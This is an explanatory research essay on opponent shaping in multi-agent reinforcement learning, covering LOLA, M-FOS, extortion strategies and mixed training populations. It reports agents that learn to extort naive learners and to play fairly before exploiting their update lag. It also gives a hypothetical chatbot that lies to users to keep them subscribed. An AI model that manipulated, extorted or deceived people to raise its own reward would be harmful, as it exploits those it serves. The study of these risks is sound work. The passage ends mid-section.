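# Opponent shaping and whether it trains AI systems to manipulate

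## Opponent shaping and the question of manipulation

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own numerical reward. An ordinary learner treats the other participants as fixed features of the environment. Opponent shaping trains an agent on the reward it collects while the others are learning, so the agent can earn more reward by changing what they learn. "Co-player" would be a better term than "opponent", because the methods mostly concern games in which both sides can gain.

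*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced opponent shaping as a way to get self-interested programs to cooperate. Later experiments have produced cooperation, but also agents that push their co-players into lopsided arrangements in which the agents keep most of the gain. Language models now act as agents alongside other models and people, and Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that the same ability could serve an adversary or help a group to coordinate. It is an open question whether the training itself favours exploiting others or reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and much of the evidence comes from one small game.

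### Why ordinary learners end up defecting

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an explanatory article, gives the stakes in years of prison. Two cooperators serve one year each and two defectors serve two. If only one player defects, that player walks free and the other serves three years. Written as rewards (the row player's first):

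| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

These payoffs work as if both players start at −2, and each one who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 2. In a single round, defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way finish at −2 each when they could have had −1. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing their move alone.

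In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and remember what happened. A simple strategy consists of five numbers, the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Repetition makes cooperation more viable because one cooperative move may bring another in return. The best-known simple strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the co-player's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Two tit-for-tat players earn −1 each, and neither gains by switching strategies, so the repeated game has a good equilibrium as well as the bad one.

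Learning programs tend to settle on mutual defection. A naive learner plays some rounds, estimates how changing each of its five probabilities would affect its reward, and moves each one slightly in the direction that raises the reward. It treats the co-player's strategy as fixed. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability p after a cooperative move and with probability q after a defection. Cooperating then lowers the learner's reward by 1 point now and raises it by 2(p − q) in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds q by more than a half. The gap is rarely that large between the random probabilities of two newly initialised programs, so both learn to defect more. As each program's chance of cooperating falls towards zero in every situation, the gap shrinks, which gives the other even less reason to cooperate. Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that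 pairs of naive learners finished with an average reward of −1.98 per round.

Each step a naive learner takes is sensible if its co-player stays fixed. But Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that the co-player keeps changing, and that it learns from histories the learner's own moves help create. A naive learner cannot account for this.

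### A reward that spans the co-player's learning

A shaper, or learning-aware agent, is one whose training does take it into account. Let θₜ be the shaper's policy in game t (a game here being a whole series of rounds), ψₜ the co-player's policy, and R(θₜ, ψₜ) the reward the shaper gets from that game. A naive learner tries to raise R for the game in front of it, with ψ held fixed. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, train their agent to maximise the sum

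J = Σₜ R(θₜ, ψₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, T

while the co-player updates its policy between games. If the co-player is a naive learner with reward R′ and learning rate α, its update is

ψₜ₊₁ = ψₜ + α ∇R′(θₜ, ψₜ)

where ∇R′ is the direction of change in ψ that raises the co-player's reward fastest. The run of games during which the co-player learns is the inner loop. Once the run is over, the outer loop adjusts the shaper in light of the total and starts again with a fresh co-player.

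Because rewards are summed, a shaper can gain by giving up points early. It may return a cooperative move early on, giving up 1 point that a naive learner would have kept. If the co-player learns to cooperate in most later rounds as a result, the shaper gets 2 points in each of those rounds.

The co-player's reward does not appear in J. It matters only through the update rule, because a naive learner updates its policy to increase its own reward. A shaper can therefore lead the co-player only through steps that look like improvements when the co-player takes them. This is a weak safeguard, because the shaper can change its own policy afterward, and a step that was an improvement against the old policy may leave the co-player worse off against the new one.

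An agent using Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method from 2017, calculates the update Δψ that a naive co-player is about to make to its parameters ψ. The agent then adjusts its own parameters θ to raise R(θ, ψ + Δψ), its reward after that update. The adjustment is the gradient a naive learner would follow plus a correction, which multiplies the effect of ψ on the agent's reward by the effect of θ on Δψ. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 they would get from full cooperation.

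The correction also limited the method. It needs second-order derivatives, which are noisy when an agent has to estimate them from sampled games. Lu and colleagues add that the calculation requires access to the co-player's learning algorithm and looks only a few updates ahead. It is also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. They instead used meta-learning, which treats the whole inner loop as one long episode and uses a standard reinforcement learning or evolutionary algorithm to discover which early behaviour leads to high reward later. This method doesn't differentiate through the co-player or need a model of how the co-player learns. The shaper does need a supply of co-players to practise on, so it learns the habits that earned high reward against that particular training population.

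### Extortion, and how close it lies to tit-for-tat

Five years before LOLA, Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* how a player could exploit a co-player who merely adapts. They proved that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other does and however long the other's memory. Under some of these relations, called extortionate, the co-player still does best by cooperating, but the extortioner gets a disproportionate share of the gain.

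With the payoffs above, one such strategy is to cooperate with probability 5/7 after the co-player has cooperated and never after the co-player has defected. Each time the co-player cooperates, it loses 1 point and has a 5/7 chance of getting 2 back, which is 10/7 on average, for a net gain of 3/7. The extortioner receives 2 points and loses 5/7 on average by sometimes cooperating in return, for a net gain of 9/7, three times as much. This ratio holds however often the co-player cooperates. The co-player can raise its own score only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's score by three times as much.

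Against a co-player that always cooperates, the extortioner earns −5/7 (about −0.71) and the co-player earns −11/7 (about −1.57). Compared with the −2 that each gets from mutual defection, these are gains of 9/7 and 3/7. The table compares this with two simpler strategies.

| First player's strategy | Returns a cooperative move | What a learning co-player settles on | First player's reward | Co-player's reward |
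|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | never | defection | −2 | −2 |
| Extortion | 5 times in 7 | cooperation | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| Tit-for-tat | always | cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Plain defection would earn more than extortion if the co-player kept cooperating, but a learner will not keep doing so. The extortioner therefore has to let the co-player gain something from cooperating. With these payoffs, it must reciprocate more than half of the co-player's cooperative moves, because at one half the co-player only breaks even. The highest payoff a fixed strategy of this type can approach is therefore −0.5.

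Press and Dyson also tested whether an adapting player would end up being extorted. They used different payoffs (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection) and an extortioner whose surplus over mutual defection was five times the co-player's. The co-player followed its own reward gradient in small steps, which is essentially naive learning. In ten runs with different assumptions about which probabilities it could change most easily, it always ended at full cooperation, scoring about 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. They had no general proof that this must happen, but none of the larger number of runs they tried got stuck before reaching full cooperation.

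Raising the 5/7 in the example to 1 gives tit-for-tat. In the online discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Press describes tit-for-tat as a limiting case of the extortionate family, the one in which neither side takes a larger share. Fair and extortionate players both punish defection and teach a naive learner to cooperate, so a rising rate of cooperation by the co-player in an experiment isn't evidence that the shaper is treating it fairly. Judging fairness requires looking at how the two divide the gain.

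Extortion has two weaknesses. First, a co-player who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, even though this lowers both players' scores. Press and Dyson say such a player has a theory of mind, and compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusal is useless against an extortioner that will never adjust. Second, extortion fails against another extortioner. In the same online discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak observe that two players who each insist on doing twice as well as the other both end up with nothing. In the worked example, each failure to return a cooperative move makes the other side defect, until both score −2.

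### Influence, exploitation and manipulation

When a tit-for-tat player influences its co-player to cooperate, both are better off, with a payoff of −1 each, and nobody would object. A player that reciprocates only five of every seven cooperative moves also teaches its co-player to cooperate, but it exploits the co-player, gaining by holding it at −1.57 instead of the −1 that fair cooperation would give.

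Someone defending an extortioner could reply that the co-player would have earned −2 without it. Judging that reply requires a no-shaper baseline, meaning what the co-player earns when an ordinary learner takes the shaper's place. Garcia Segura and colleagues build theirs by training two naive language models against each other. In the LOLA experiments, which used smaller programs, a naive learner earned −1.99 per round with another naive learner and −1.54 with a LOLA agent. The shaper's presence therefore helped it, although the LOLA agent earned more, at −1.28, and both earned less than −1. In the severe form of exploitation, the co-player ends up below the baseline. The agent built by Lu and colleagues did this to a naive learner, which earned −2.14 against a baseline of −1.98.

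The two standards can conflict. An extortioner benefits the other player compared with the baseline but exploits it compared with fair cooperation, so it is worth checking which standard a claim about "beneficial" shaping uses.

Manipulation is a narrower idea than opponent shaping. It is influence that training has selected because it benefits the influencer, that works without the target's informed agreement, and that goes against the target's interests. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on subscription renewals, and the chatbot learns to falsely tell anyone who mentions cancelling that they will lose their saved work. Training reinforces this claim because it increases renewals, and users who believe it keep paying for a subscription they had decided to cancel.

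Other definitions use different criteria. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes covertness central, and defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user. If covertness is required, a guilt trip, an example in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), may not count, because it can work even when the target sees what is happening. An extortioner's strategy can be just as open. Intent is also hard to apply, because a small network that outputs five probabilities has no plan to inspect. Asking whether training selected the behaviour because it increased reward avoids the need to find a plan.

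The condition about informed agreement is trivially met when the target is a naive learner, because such a program does not model others as having aims. Whether the shaping counts as manipulation then depends only on harm. Experiments on game-playing agents can measure exploitation, but they provide little evidence about manipulation in the full sense, which requires a target who could have agreed or declined.

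A strategy also differs from a disposition, which is a tendency that persists across situations, including ones absent from training. An agent that extorts in the prisoner's dilemma may have learned only a set of numbers that works well in that game. For the simplest games, the network of Lu and colleagues outputs those numbers directly and cannot be run in any other setting. A language model uses the same weights to choose a move in a game and to advise a customer, so what it learns in the game could carry over to its advice, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

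### Two expectations about what the training selects

Some expect shaping to select for exploitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation article states this view most plainly, drawing on the results of Lu and colleagues: without other constraints, their agents learn to extort co-players whenever they can. The article suggests that highly intelligent future agents might extort by default. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists the method under "exploitation", as a way for one agent to shape another's training coercively. The reasoning is that J contains only the shaper's own reward, and extortion earns more reward than fairness against a co-player that simply follows its gradient. The article also describes exceptions. The agents cooperated with copies of themselves, and they led naive learners to full cooperation when the trainers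 rewarded them for the average score of all players.

The other expectation is that learning awareness teaches reciprocity. Foerster and colleagues said that LOLA agents "cooperate out of self-interest", and warned that artificial agents that never develop reciprocity would be disastrous for the people who live with them. Meulemans and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which adding one learning-aware agent to a group of naive learners often left everyone better off. Most recently, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents able to extort one another push each other into cooperating, provided they train in a sufficiently varied population. In evolutionary game theory, *From extortion to generosity* (2013) similarly reports that selection replaces extortioners with generous strategies in all but very small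 populations.

The two camps disagree less than they first appear to. Weis and colleagues adopt an explanation of cooperation from Meulemans and colleagues that starts from extortion as the best strategy against a naive learner. When Weis and colleagues test the mechanism stage by stage, their own agents learn to extort before they learn to cooperate. Neither side thinks the shaper acquires any concern for its co-player. They disagree about which kind of co-players a shaper will face. If the co-players can shape back, extortion stops working and the agent has to learn something else, but in a population of naive learners it has no reason to stop extorting.

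Much depends on how closely people resemble naive learners. Someone who drifts towards whatever an automated system rewards is effectively close to one. But experiments with extortionate players have shown that people also refuse unfair splits even when refusing leaves them worse off, and a shaper that met such refusals in training would have had to take them into account.

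## Model-Free Opponent Shaping: an agent trained against naive learners

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, gave the first clear demonstration of how much a shaper can influence a naive learner. For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agent is a small network with a single hidden layer of 256 units. It takes in the five cooperation probabilities that each player used in the last game and outputs its own five for the next game.

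### How the training works

Lu and colleagues treat the co-player's whole course of learning as a game in its own right, which they call the meta-game. A single move in the meta-game is the choice of a policy for an entire iterated prisoner's dilemma, and the reward for that move is the score from that game. Training goes like this:

1. Both players start with random policies.
2. They play a full game. The program calculates the expected scores directly from the two sets of probabilities, so luck plays no part.
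3. The naive learner takes one gradient step that would raise its own score against the policy it has just faced.
4. At the same time, the M-FOS network reads both policies from the finished game and outputs M-FOS's policy for the next one.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the players have completed 100 games.
6. An optimiser then adjusts the network to raise M-FOS's total over all 100 games, and training returns to step 1 with a fresh learner.

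The first five steps are the inner loop and the sixth is the outer loop. The network is a "meta-policy" because its output is itself a policy. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* with 1,024 outer-loop updates and 4,096 learners per update, so the network trained against about four million learners.

M-FOS is "model-free" in the sense that it is never given the co-player's learning rule, learning rate or payoffs, and has to learn their effects from experience. But in the prisoner's dilemma it observes the co-player's exact action probabilities after every game, which a player could not normally know.

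For step 6, Lu and colleagues tried two optimisers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes small adjustments towards choices that earned more than expected. A genetic algorithm tests 2,048 randomly altered versions of the network, keeps the best one and repeats. Both maximise the same total, but the agents they produce treat the co-player quite differently.

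### Pushing a naive learner below mutual defection

Against a naive learner, M-FOS averages −0.51 per round and the learner averages −2.14, below its baseline of −1.98 without a shaper. When Lee and colleagues reran the experiment with the original payoffs, M-FOS averaged about −0.475 and the learner about −2.175 in both runs.

Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2, so one can work backwards from these scores to behaviour. If M-FOS cooperates in a fraction a of rounds and the learner in a fraction b, then

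−2 − a + 2b = −0.51

−2 − b + 2a = −2.14

which gives a ≈ 0.40 and b ≈ 0.95. The learner cooperates almost all the time and gets back about 43 cooperative moves for every 100 it makes.

A fixed extortion strategy could not achieve this, because it has to reciprocate more than half of the learner's cooperative moves to keep the learner cooperating. No fixed strategy can hold a best-responding co-player below −2, because a player who always defects gets at least −2 against anyone. The learner's average can stay below −2 only if it never settles on a best response.

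M-FOS keeps the naive learner from settling by exploiting a lag in the learner's updates. The learner updates after each game in response to the policy it just faced, but M-FOS may have switched to a different one by the next game. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation article, the learner's gradient steps are also too small to reach the best reply in one update.

Lu and colleagues' plots of the policies over a run show two phases. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates reliably. A plausible selfish reason for starting fairly is that tit-for-tat gives the learner a stronger push towards cooperation than extortion does. Each cooperative move earns the learner a net gain of 1 point under tit-for-tat, compared with 3/7 of a point under the extortion strategy that reciprocates five cooperative moves in seven.

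M-FOS then alternates between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. When it defects against a learner that is still cooperating, it gets 0 and the learner gets −3. The learner's next update moves it towards defection, but M-FOS has already gone back to extorting. Cooperation now scores better for the learner than defection, so the following update moves it back towards cooperation. If a learner always cooperated, and played half its games against plain defection and half against an extortioner that cooperates five rounds in seven, it would average −2.29 and M-FOS would average −0.36. The actual scores are less extreme, as one would expect, because M-FOS opens fairly and the learner does not always cooperate.

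Anyone who watched only the first few games would therefore take M-FOS for a reciprocator. Its final policy wouldn't explain the result either, because the effect depends on the order of the policies. Lee and colleagues checked this for DUOS, their newer shaper, which learns a rule for updating its policy. By the end of a run against DUOS, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds. When they replayed the runs using DUOS's final policy from the first game, the learner cooperated in 14.1%.

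### How much of the gain comes from the lag

Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a co-player with no lag, which sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, which is better than the −1 each player gets from mutual cooperation. The policy it learned was close to the extortion that Press and Dyson had described, and the two players' scores fell nearly on a straight line that favoured M-FOS. The five-in-seven extortioner also earns −0.71 against a full cooperator.

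So M-FOS gains from both extortion and the learner's lag in adapting. Extortion works even against a co-player that adapts perfectly to each policy. The lag seems to add roughly another 0.2 points per round to M-FOS's score, and it pushes the learner's score below −2.

In matching pennies, M-FOS can gain only from the naive learner's lag in adapting. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins a point if the two match while the other wins if they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so there is no cooperation to extort, and a player who picks heads at random half the time cannot lose on average. M-FOS still took 0.20 points per round from a naive learner by repeatedly drawing it towards one side of the coin and switching before it caught up. LOLA, which looks only a short way ahead, drifted towards picking at random and earned 0.02.

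How low the learner's score falls in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs and the length of the run. Lee and colleagues held a tournament in which mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, mutual defection earned each 1, and a lone defector got 5 while the other player got nothing. Over runs of 50 games, M-FOS averaged 3.88 points per round against a naive learner, which averaged 1.08. The learner's score was slightly higher than it would have been under mutual defection, though it got almost nothing for its cooperation.

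M-FOS learned to extort although nobody designed it to. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, that the researchers had not expected this. Theorists had described the strategy only ten years earlier, and the network learned it without being given any of their work. M-FOS is therefore a fairly clean test of what the reward alone selects for when the co-players are naive learners.

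### The same reward with two optimisers

Lu and colleagues report the better of the two optimisers' results for each co-player in their main table, and each optimiser's results separately in an appendix. The co-players are a naive learner, a LOLA agent and M-MAML, an agent that learns a good starting policy (close to tit-for-tat) and then updates like a naive learner. Each cell gives M-FOS's score first.

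| Co-player | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

M-FOS exploited LOLA only when it was trained with the genetic algorithm. With PPO, the two agents came close to full mutual cooperation, but M-FOS earned 0.3 points per round less. Both optimisers were maximising the same total against the same co-player, so the agents cooperated because PPO missed a more profitable strategy. The result doesn't show that M-FOS becomes cooperative when it meets a more sophisticated co-player.

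Against the naive learner, PPO found a more profitable strategy than the genetic algorithm did. The genetic algorithm's agent left the learner at −1.69, better than the −1.98 it would have earned with another naive learner. This is still exploitation, since M-FOS's gain over mutual defection was about four times the learner's. But whether M-FOS appears to make naive learners better or worse off depends on which of the two agents is tested, with the PPO agent leaving them worse off.

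In all three rows, the optimiser that earned M-FOS a higher score left the co-player with a lower one and reduced the two players' combined score. Three pairings in one small game are not enough to establish a general rule, but they count against the idea that the exploitation comes from poor training and would disappear with better optimisation.

M-FOS sometimes earns less than its opponent. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100. M-FOS earned 0.97 against a naive learner, which got −1.03, but it lost to LOLA, −0.94 to 0.87. LOLA tends to commit to going straight after its first update, and M-FOS, which had to begin with a random policy, did best by giving way. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its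 opening policy, it beat LOLA 0.5 to −1.5. A shaper can therefore learn to yield to a co-player that refuses to, but if both refuse, both do very badly, as two LOLA agents did when they averaged −85.96 each.

### The Coin Game and its limits as evidence

The Coin Game is a harder test because M-FOS cannot see the co-player's policy, though it still sees both players' latest rewards. A red and a blue player move around a three-by-three grid that contains red and blue coins. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that player. If both players pick up every coin they can, regardless of colour, they average zero points. M-FOS uses two networks here, one to play and another to summarise the record of the last game for it.

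Over 16 games, M-FOS totalled 44.26 points and the naive learner −24.62. Two naive learners playing each other got 4.25 each. As the games went on, the learner playing M-FOS picked up a growing share of the coins in its own colour and left more of the other coins to M-FOS. When Lee and colleagues reran the original code, the gap was much wider, with M-FOS at 70.89 and the learner at −75.00, although only two of their three runs met the standard they had set beforehand.

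*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. First, by late in training the shaper is an expert at moving around the grid and each new learner is a beginner, so the shaper can score well simply by taking every coin first, which stops the learner from learning anything. Second, the positions of players and coins often show who has just taken what, so an agent with almost no memory could do as well as one that tracks how its co-player is changing.

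The learner also did much better in their own M-FOS experiments, which used a game with the same payoffs. They trained M-FOS with evolution strategies, which, like the genetic algorithm, test random variations of the network. M-FOS earned 3.13 per game and the learner 2.27, compared with 0.47 and 0.26 for two naive learners, so both players gained. The Coin Game results therefore don't settle whether M-FOS helps or harms a naive learner, and the optimiser again seems to matter a good deal.

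Khan and colleagues built a successor, SHAPER, which replaces M-FOS's two networks with one whose memory carries over from game to game. In a prisoner's dilemma of limited length, SHAPER beat the learner by more than M-FOS did, scoring −0.1 to the learner's −2.8, compared with −0.6 to −2.3 for M-FOS. But in a larger grid-world version of the dilemma, SHAPER earned 22.44 and its co-player 21.49, while two naive learners playing each other earned 5.56 each.

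### Training against copies of itself

M-FOS agents can also learn to cooperate if they are gradually paired with each other during training. Two learners that start from random policies in a game with several equilibria may end up in any of them, so Lu and colleagues start each agent against naive learners and then phase in other M-FOS agents. The probability that an agent's next co-player is a naive learner, λ, starts at 1 and falls to 0. Lee and colleagues found in the original code that λ drops by 0.0015 per update and reaches zero after 667 of the 1,024 updates, after which the agents train only against each other.

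Each agent still trains on its own reward. By the end of training, both average −1.01 per round, compared with −1 for full cooperation, and their policies are close to tit-for-tat. Meulemans and colleagues later traced this result to the pressure that an extortioner puts on another shaper to cooperate more.

The schedule is essential. In the tournament where full cooperation earned 3 points, Lee and colleagues also tested M-FOS agents that had trained only against naive learners, pairing them with copies of themselves. These agents finished near the bottom in the prisoner's dilemma, while agents trained on the schedule earned 2.988. The schedule works less reliably in the Coin Game. Lu and colleagues reported 20.56 points for each M-FOS agent, but three reruns by Lee and colleagues gave 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42. All three beat the 4.25 of two naive learners, but only one passed the replication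 test.

Lu and colleagues trained the algorithms separately for each pairing, so M-FOS's cooperation with its equals and its exploitation of naive learners come from different training runs. DUOS, which Lee and colleagues trained against a mixture that included both copies of itself and naive learners, shows both behaviours in a single agent. Two copies both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds, but against a naive learner DUOS was cooperating in only 16.4% of rounds by the end. Good behaviour towards equals is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will treat a weaker co-player.

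### From a naive learner to a person

The PPO-trained agent meets two of the conditions for manipulation. Training selected its influence because it increased the agent's reward, and that influence left the naive learner worse off. The third condition, the lack of informed agreement, is trivial here. M-FOS does establish that even a very simple shaper can learn to win cooperation by dealing fairly and then exploit it. A network with ten inputs learned to do this without any representation of beliefs, feelings or other minds.

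The naive learner was an unusually easy target, though. M-FOS could read its exact probabilities, which nobody can do with a person. The learner also reacted the same way every time and considered only the last game. A person cheated several times after a friendly start might notice the pattern or stop playing. It is also unclear whether the method would carry over to more capable systems. Meulemans and colleagues found that the M-FOS update failed to produce shaping in sequence models, the broad family that includes language models.

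Adapting quickly would not be enough to protect a person. The co-player that found its best reply to every policy was still extorted, because the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate. A better defence is to refuse unfair terms even when refusing leaves one worse off, which the Cooperative AI Foundation article calls disciplining. The article reports no such behaviour in the artificial co-players that M-FOS trained with, except possibly in copies of M-FOS, with which it learned to share the gains equally.

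## Mixed training populations: when extortion turns into cooperation

Copies of M-FOS learned to share their gains equally, even though each copy trained on its own reward and practised on naive learners first. Two linked studies from one Google team explain how this can happen and what training population it requires. Meulemans and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) work out why extortioners that train against each other end up cooperating. Weis and colleagues (February 2026) get the same result from ordinary reinforcement learning.

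Both studies use the prisoner's dilemma from the first section with 2 added to every payoff. Mutual defection gives each player 0 per round, and mutual cooperation gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1.

### Crediting a move with what the co-player learns from it

A reinforcement learning agent improves by making the moves that led to high reward more likely, so what it learns depends on which rewards the algorithm credits to which move. Assigning credit is harder for a shaper than for an ordinary learner, because co-players rarely learn from one game at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, a naive learner plays 16 ten-round games in parallel, updates once from the whole batch, and does this for 20 batches. Each move by the shaper is a small part of the data behind an update, but the update changes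 how the learner plays in all 16 of the next games.

Meulemans and colleagues derived an update rule for this situation and called it COALA-PG, for co-agent learning-aware policy gradients. With B games running in parallel, the credit for a move in game b is

C = (1/B) × (G_b + F₁ + F₂ + … + F_B)

where G_b is the reward the shaper has yet to collect in the current game and F_k is its reward from all later games in the k-th parallel series. The rule shifts the probability of each move in proportion to its credit and sums these shifts over the batch. Later rewards count from every series, because the learner's update carries the move's influence into all of them. The current reward counts only from game b, because the move cannot affect the other games until the learner updates.

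The M-FOS rule is almost the same, but it doesn't divide G_b by B. Suppose that returning a cooperative move loses the shaper 1 point now but, through the learner's update, earns it an extra 0.1 points later in each of 16 series. The total gain of 1.6 points exceeds the loss, so COALA-PG makes the move more likely. M-FOS scores the move as −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 and makes it less likely. As the batch grows, an M-FOS agent comes closer to learning only from the current game, as a naive learner does.

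This is why M-FOS failed when Meulemans and colleagues applied its rule to a sequence model. Their agents use a small recurrent network that reads every move so far, across all the games. With COALA-PG, the agent first got naive learners to defect less, then exploited them towards the end of the series. With the M-FOS rule, the same network defected from the start and earned less. In a mixed population, M-FOS agents and naive learners ended up defecting against each other, while COALA-PG agents in the same kind of population cooperated with each other. A simpler rule that ignores the parallel games failed in the same way as M-FOS.

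Meulemans and colleagues compared only the update rules, not the complete methods, because they reconstructed the M-FOS rule from its public code and ran it on their own network. The original M-FOS agents could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because their program calculated expected scores exactly and so had no batch of sampled games to weigh.

### Why two extortioners push each other to cooperate

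To find out where the cooperation comes from, Meulemans and colleagues returned to strategies defined by five probabilities, for which they could calculate every gradient exactly. They first trained shapers against only naive learners. The shapers learned to extort, even when they began by always defecting. Over 64 training runs, their strategies closely fitted Press and Dyson's formula for extortion, while random strategies did not.

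Two of these extortioners then continued training against each other, and both became cooperative. An extortioner makes it profitable for its co-player to cooperate more, and this works on another extortioner too.

The strategy from the first section returns five cooperative moves in seven and never cooperates after a defection, so two players using it eventually stop cooperating, even if both open by cooperating. The table gives the total points each player collects before that happens.

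| First player returns | Second player returns | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 moves in 7 | 5 moves in 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| every move | 5 moves in 7 | 5 | 8 |
| every move | every move | 1 per round, without end | 1 per round, without end |

If the first player starts returning every move, its total rises from 3.5 to 5. The second player gains even more, but that gain doesn't affect the first player's training. The second player then has the same reason to return more moves, and once both return every move, cooperation never breaks down.

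More generally, a player gains by returning more moves whenever the other player returns more than half. Any strategy of this type that can extort a naive learner returns more than half, so it also gives another shaper a reason to become more generous.

### Why the population needs naive learners

Against a naive learner that has learned to cooperate every time, a shaper instead earns more by cooperating less often. It earns 1 per round if it returns every cooperative move, and 9/7 if it returns only five in seven. In a population that contains both naive learners and other shapers, a shaper's update sums the effects of both kinds of game. Games against naive learners move it from defection towards extortion, and games against other shapers move it from extortion towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers trained in this mixture learn to cooperate with each other.

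Without the naive learners, the shapers never got out of mutual defection. Each shaper updates only after a whole series of games, so no shaper sees another learn during the series, and the experience it trains on contains no evidence that returning a cooperative move would change anyone's later behaviour. A generous shaper also loses points at that stage, because the others return fewer than half of its cooperative moves.

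Naive learners in the population let agents escape mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues found that when two agents that always defect are trained in a mixed population, only one of their five probabilities changes at first, the chance of cooperating after the agent has defected and its co-player has cooperated. Raising this probability is enough to start teaching naive learners to cooperate. The two agents quickly learn to shape naive learners, but cooperation between the two rises only some time later, because shaping naive learners gives them no reason to open a game by cooperating.

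The shapers learn to cooperate with each other partly by practising extortion on weaker, short-sighted co-players. Meulemans and colleagues call the presence of these weaker agents essential.

The same pattern appeared with neural networks that learned from sampled games. Four shapers played three quarters of their games against naive learners and the rest against each other, without being told which kind of co-player they faced. Shapers trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another, but failed to cooperate when there were no naive learners.

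This last result is less secure than the mechanism behind it. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG from its description because no code is public. Their version passed a check on the experiment with only naive learners, and learned faster than the original. It failed on the mixed population, scoring 0.035 against the 0.5 they had required, and failed again with the original number of optimiser steps. This doesn't refute the result, since the description may have left out a necessary detail. But the cooperation between sampled-game shapers may depend on training settings in ways the exact calculations don't show.

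### How far ahead LOLA looks

LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat with no naive learners in their population, which seems to contradict this account. Meulemans and colleagues argue that LOLA makes up for this by simulating a naive learner. The simulation starts from the other agent's current strategy and can run for several naive updates, called look-ahead steps.

After one or two steps, the simulated learner still plays much like the other LOLA agent, so the update contains both pressures. The simulated learner responds to shaping, which moves the agent away from defection, but it also still plays like an extortioner, which moves the agent towards cooperation. After many steps, the simulated learner has changed so much that it could be any naive learner, and only the incentive to extort is left.

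Meulemans and colleagues varied the number of look-ahead steps, up to 20, over 64 training runs. Pairs of agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, and pairs that looked 20 steps ahead scored poorly. The low scores could have come from plain defection, so the researchers froze one of the 20-step strategies and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the 20-step agents had been trying to extort each other.

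They also restored the missing pressure by mixing in the ordinary gradient against the actual co-player. At 20 steps, with a weight of 0.6 on this gradient and 0.4 on LOLA's own, the agents' scores improved. In this experiment, agents became more exploitative when they looked further into a co-player's learning, and they cooperated again when they also trained against the co-player as it actually was.

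### A game about a shared river

The prisoner's dilemma offers only two moves, but cooperation in most real settings takes a sequence of actions. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also used CleanUp-lite, a small two-player grid game with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Players earn 1 point for each apple they pick. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up, stopping altogether at three patches. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each player does best if the other one cleans. A player can also zap the other, which freezes it for five steps.

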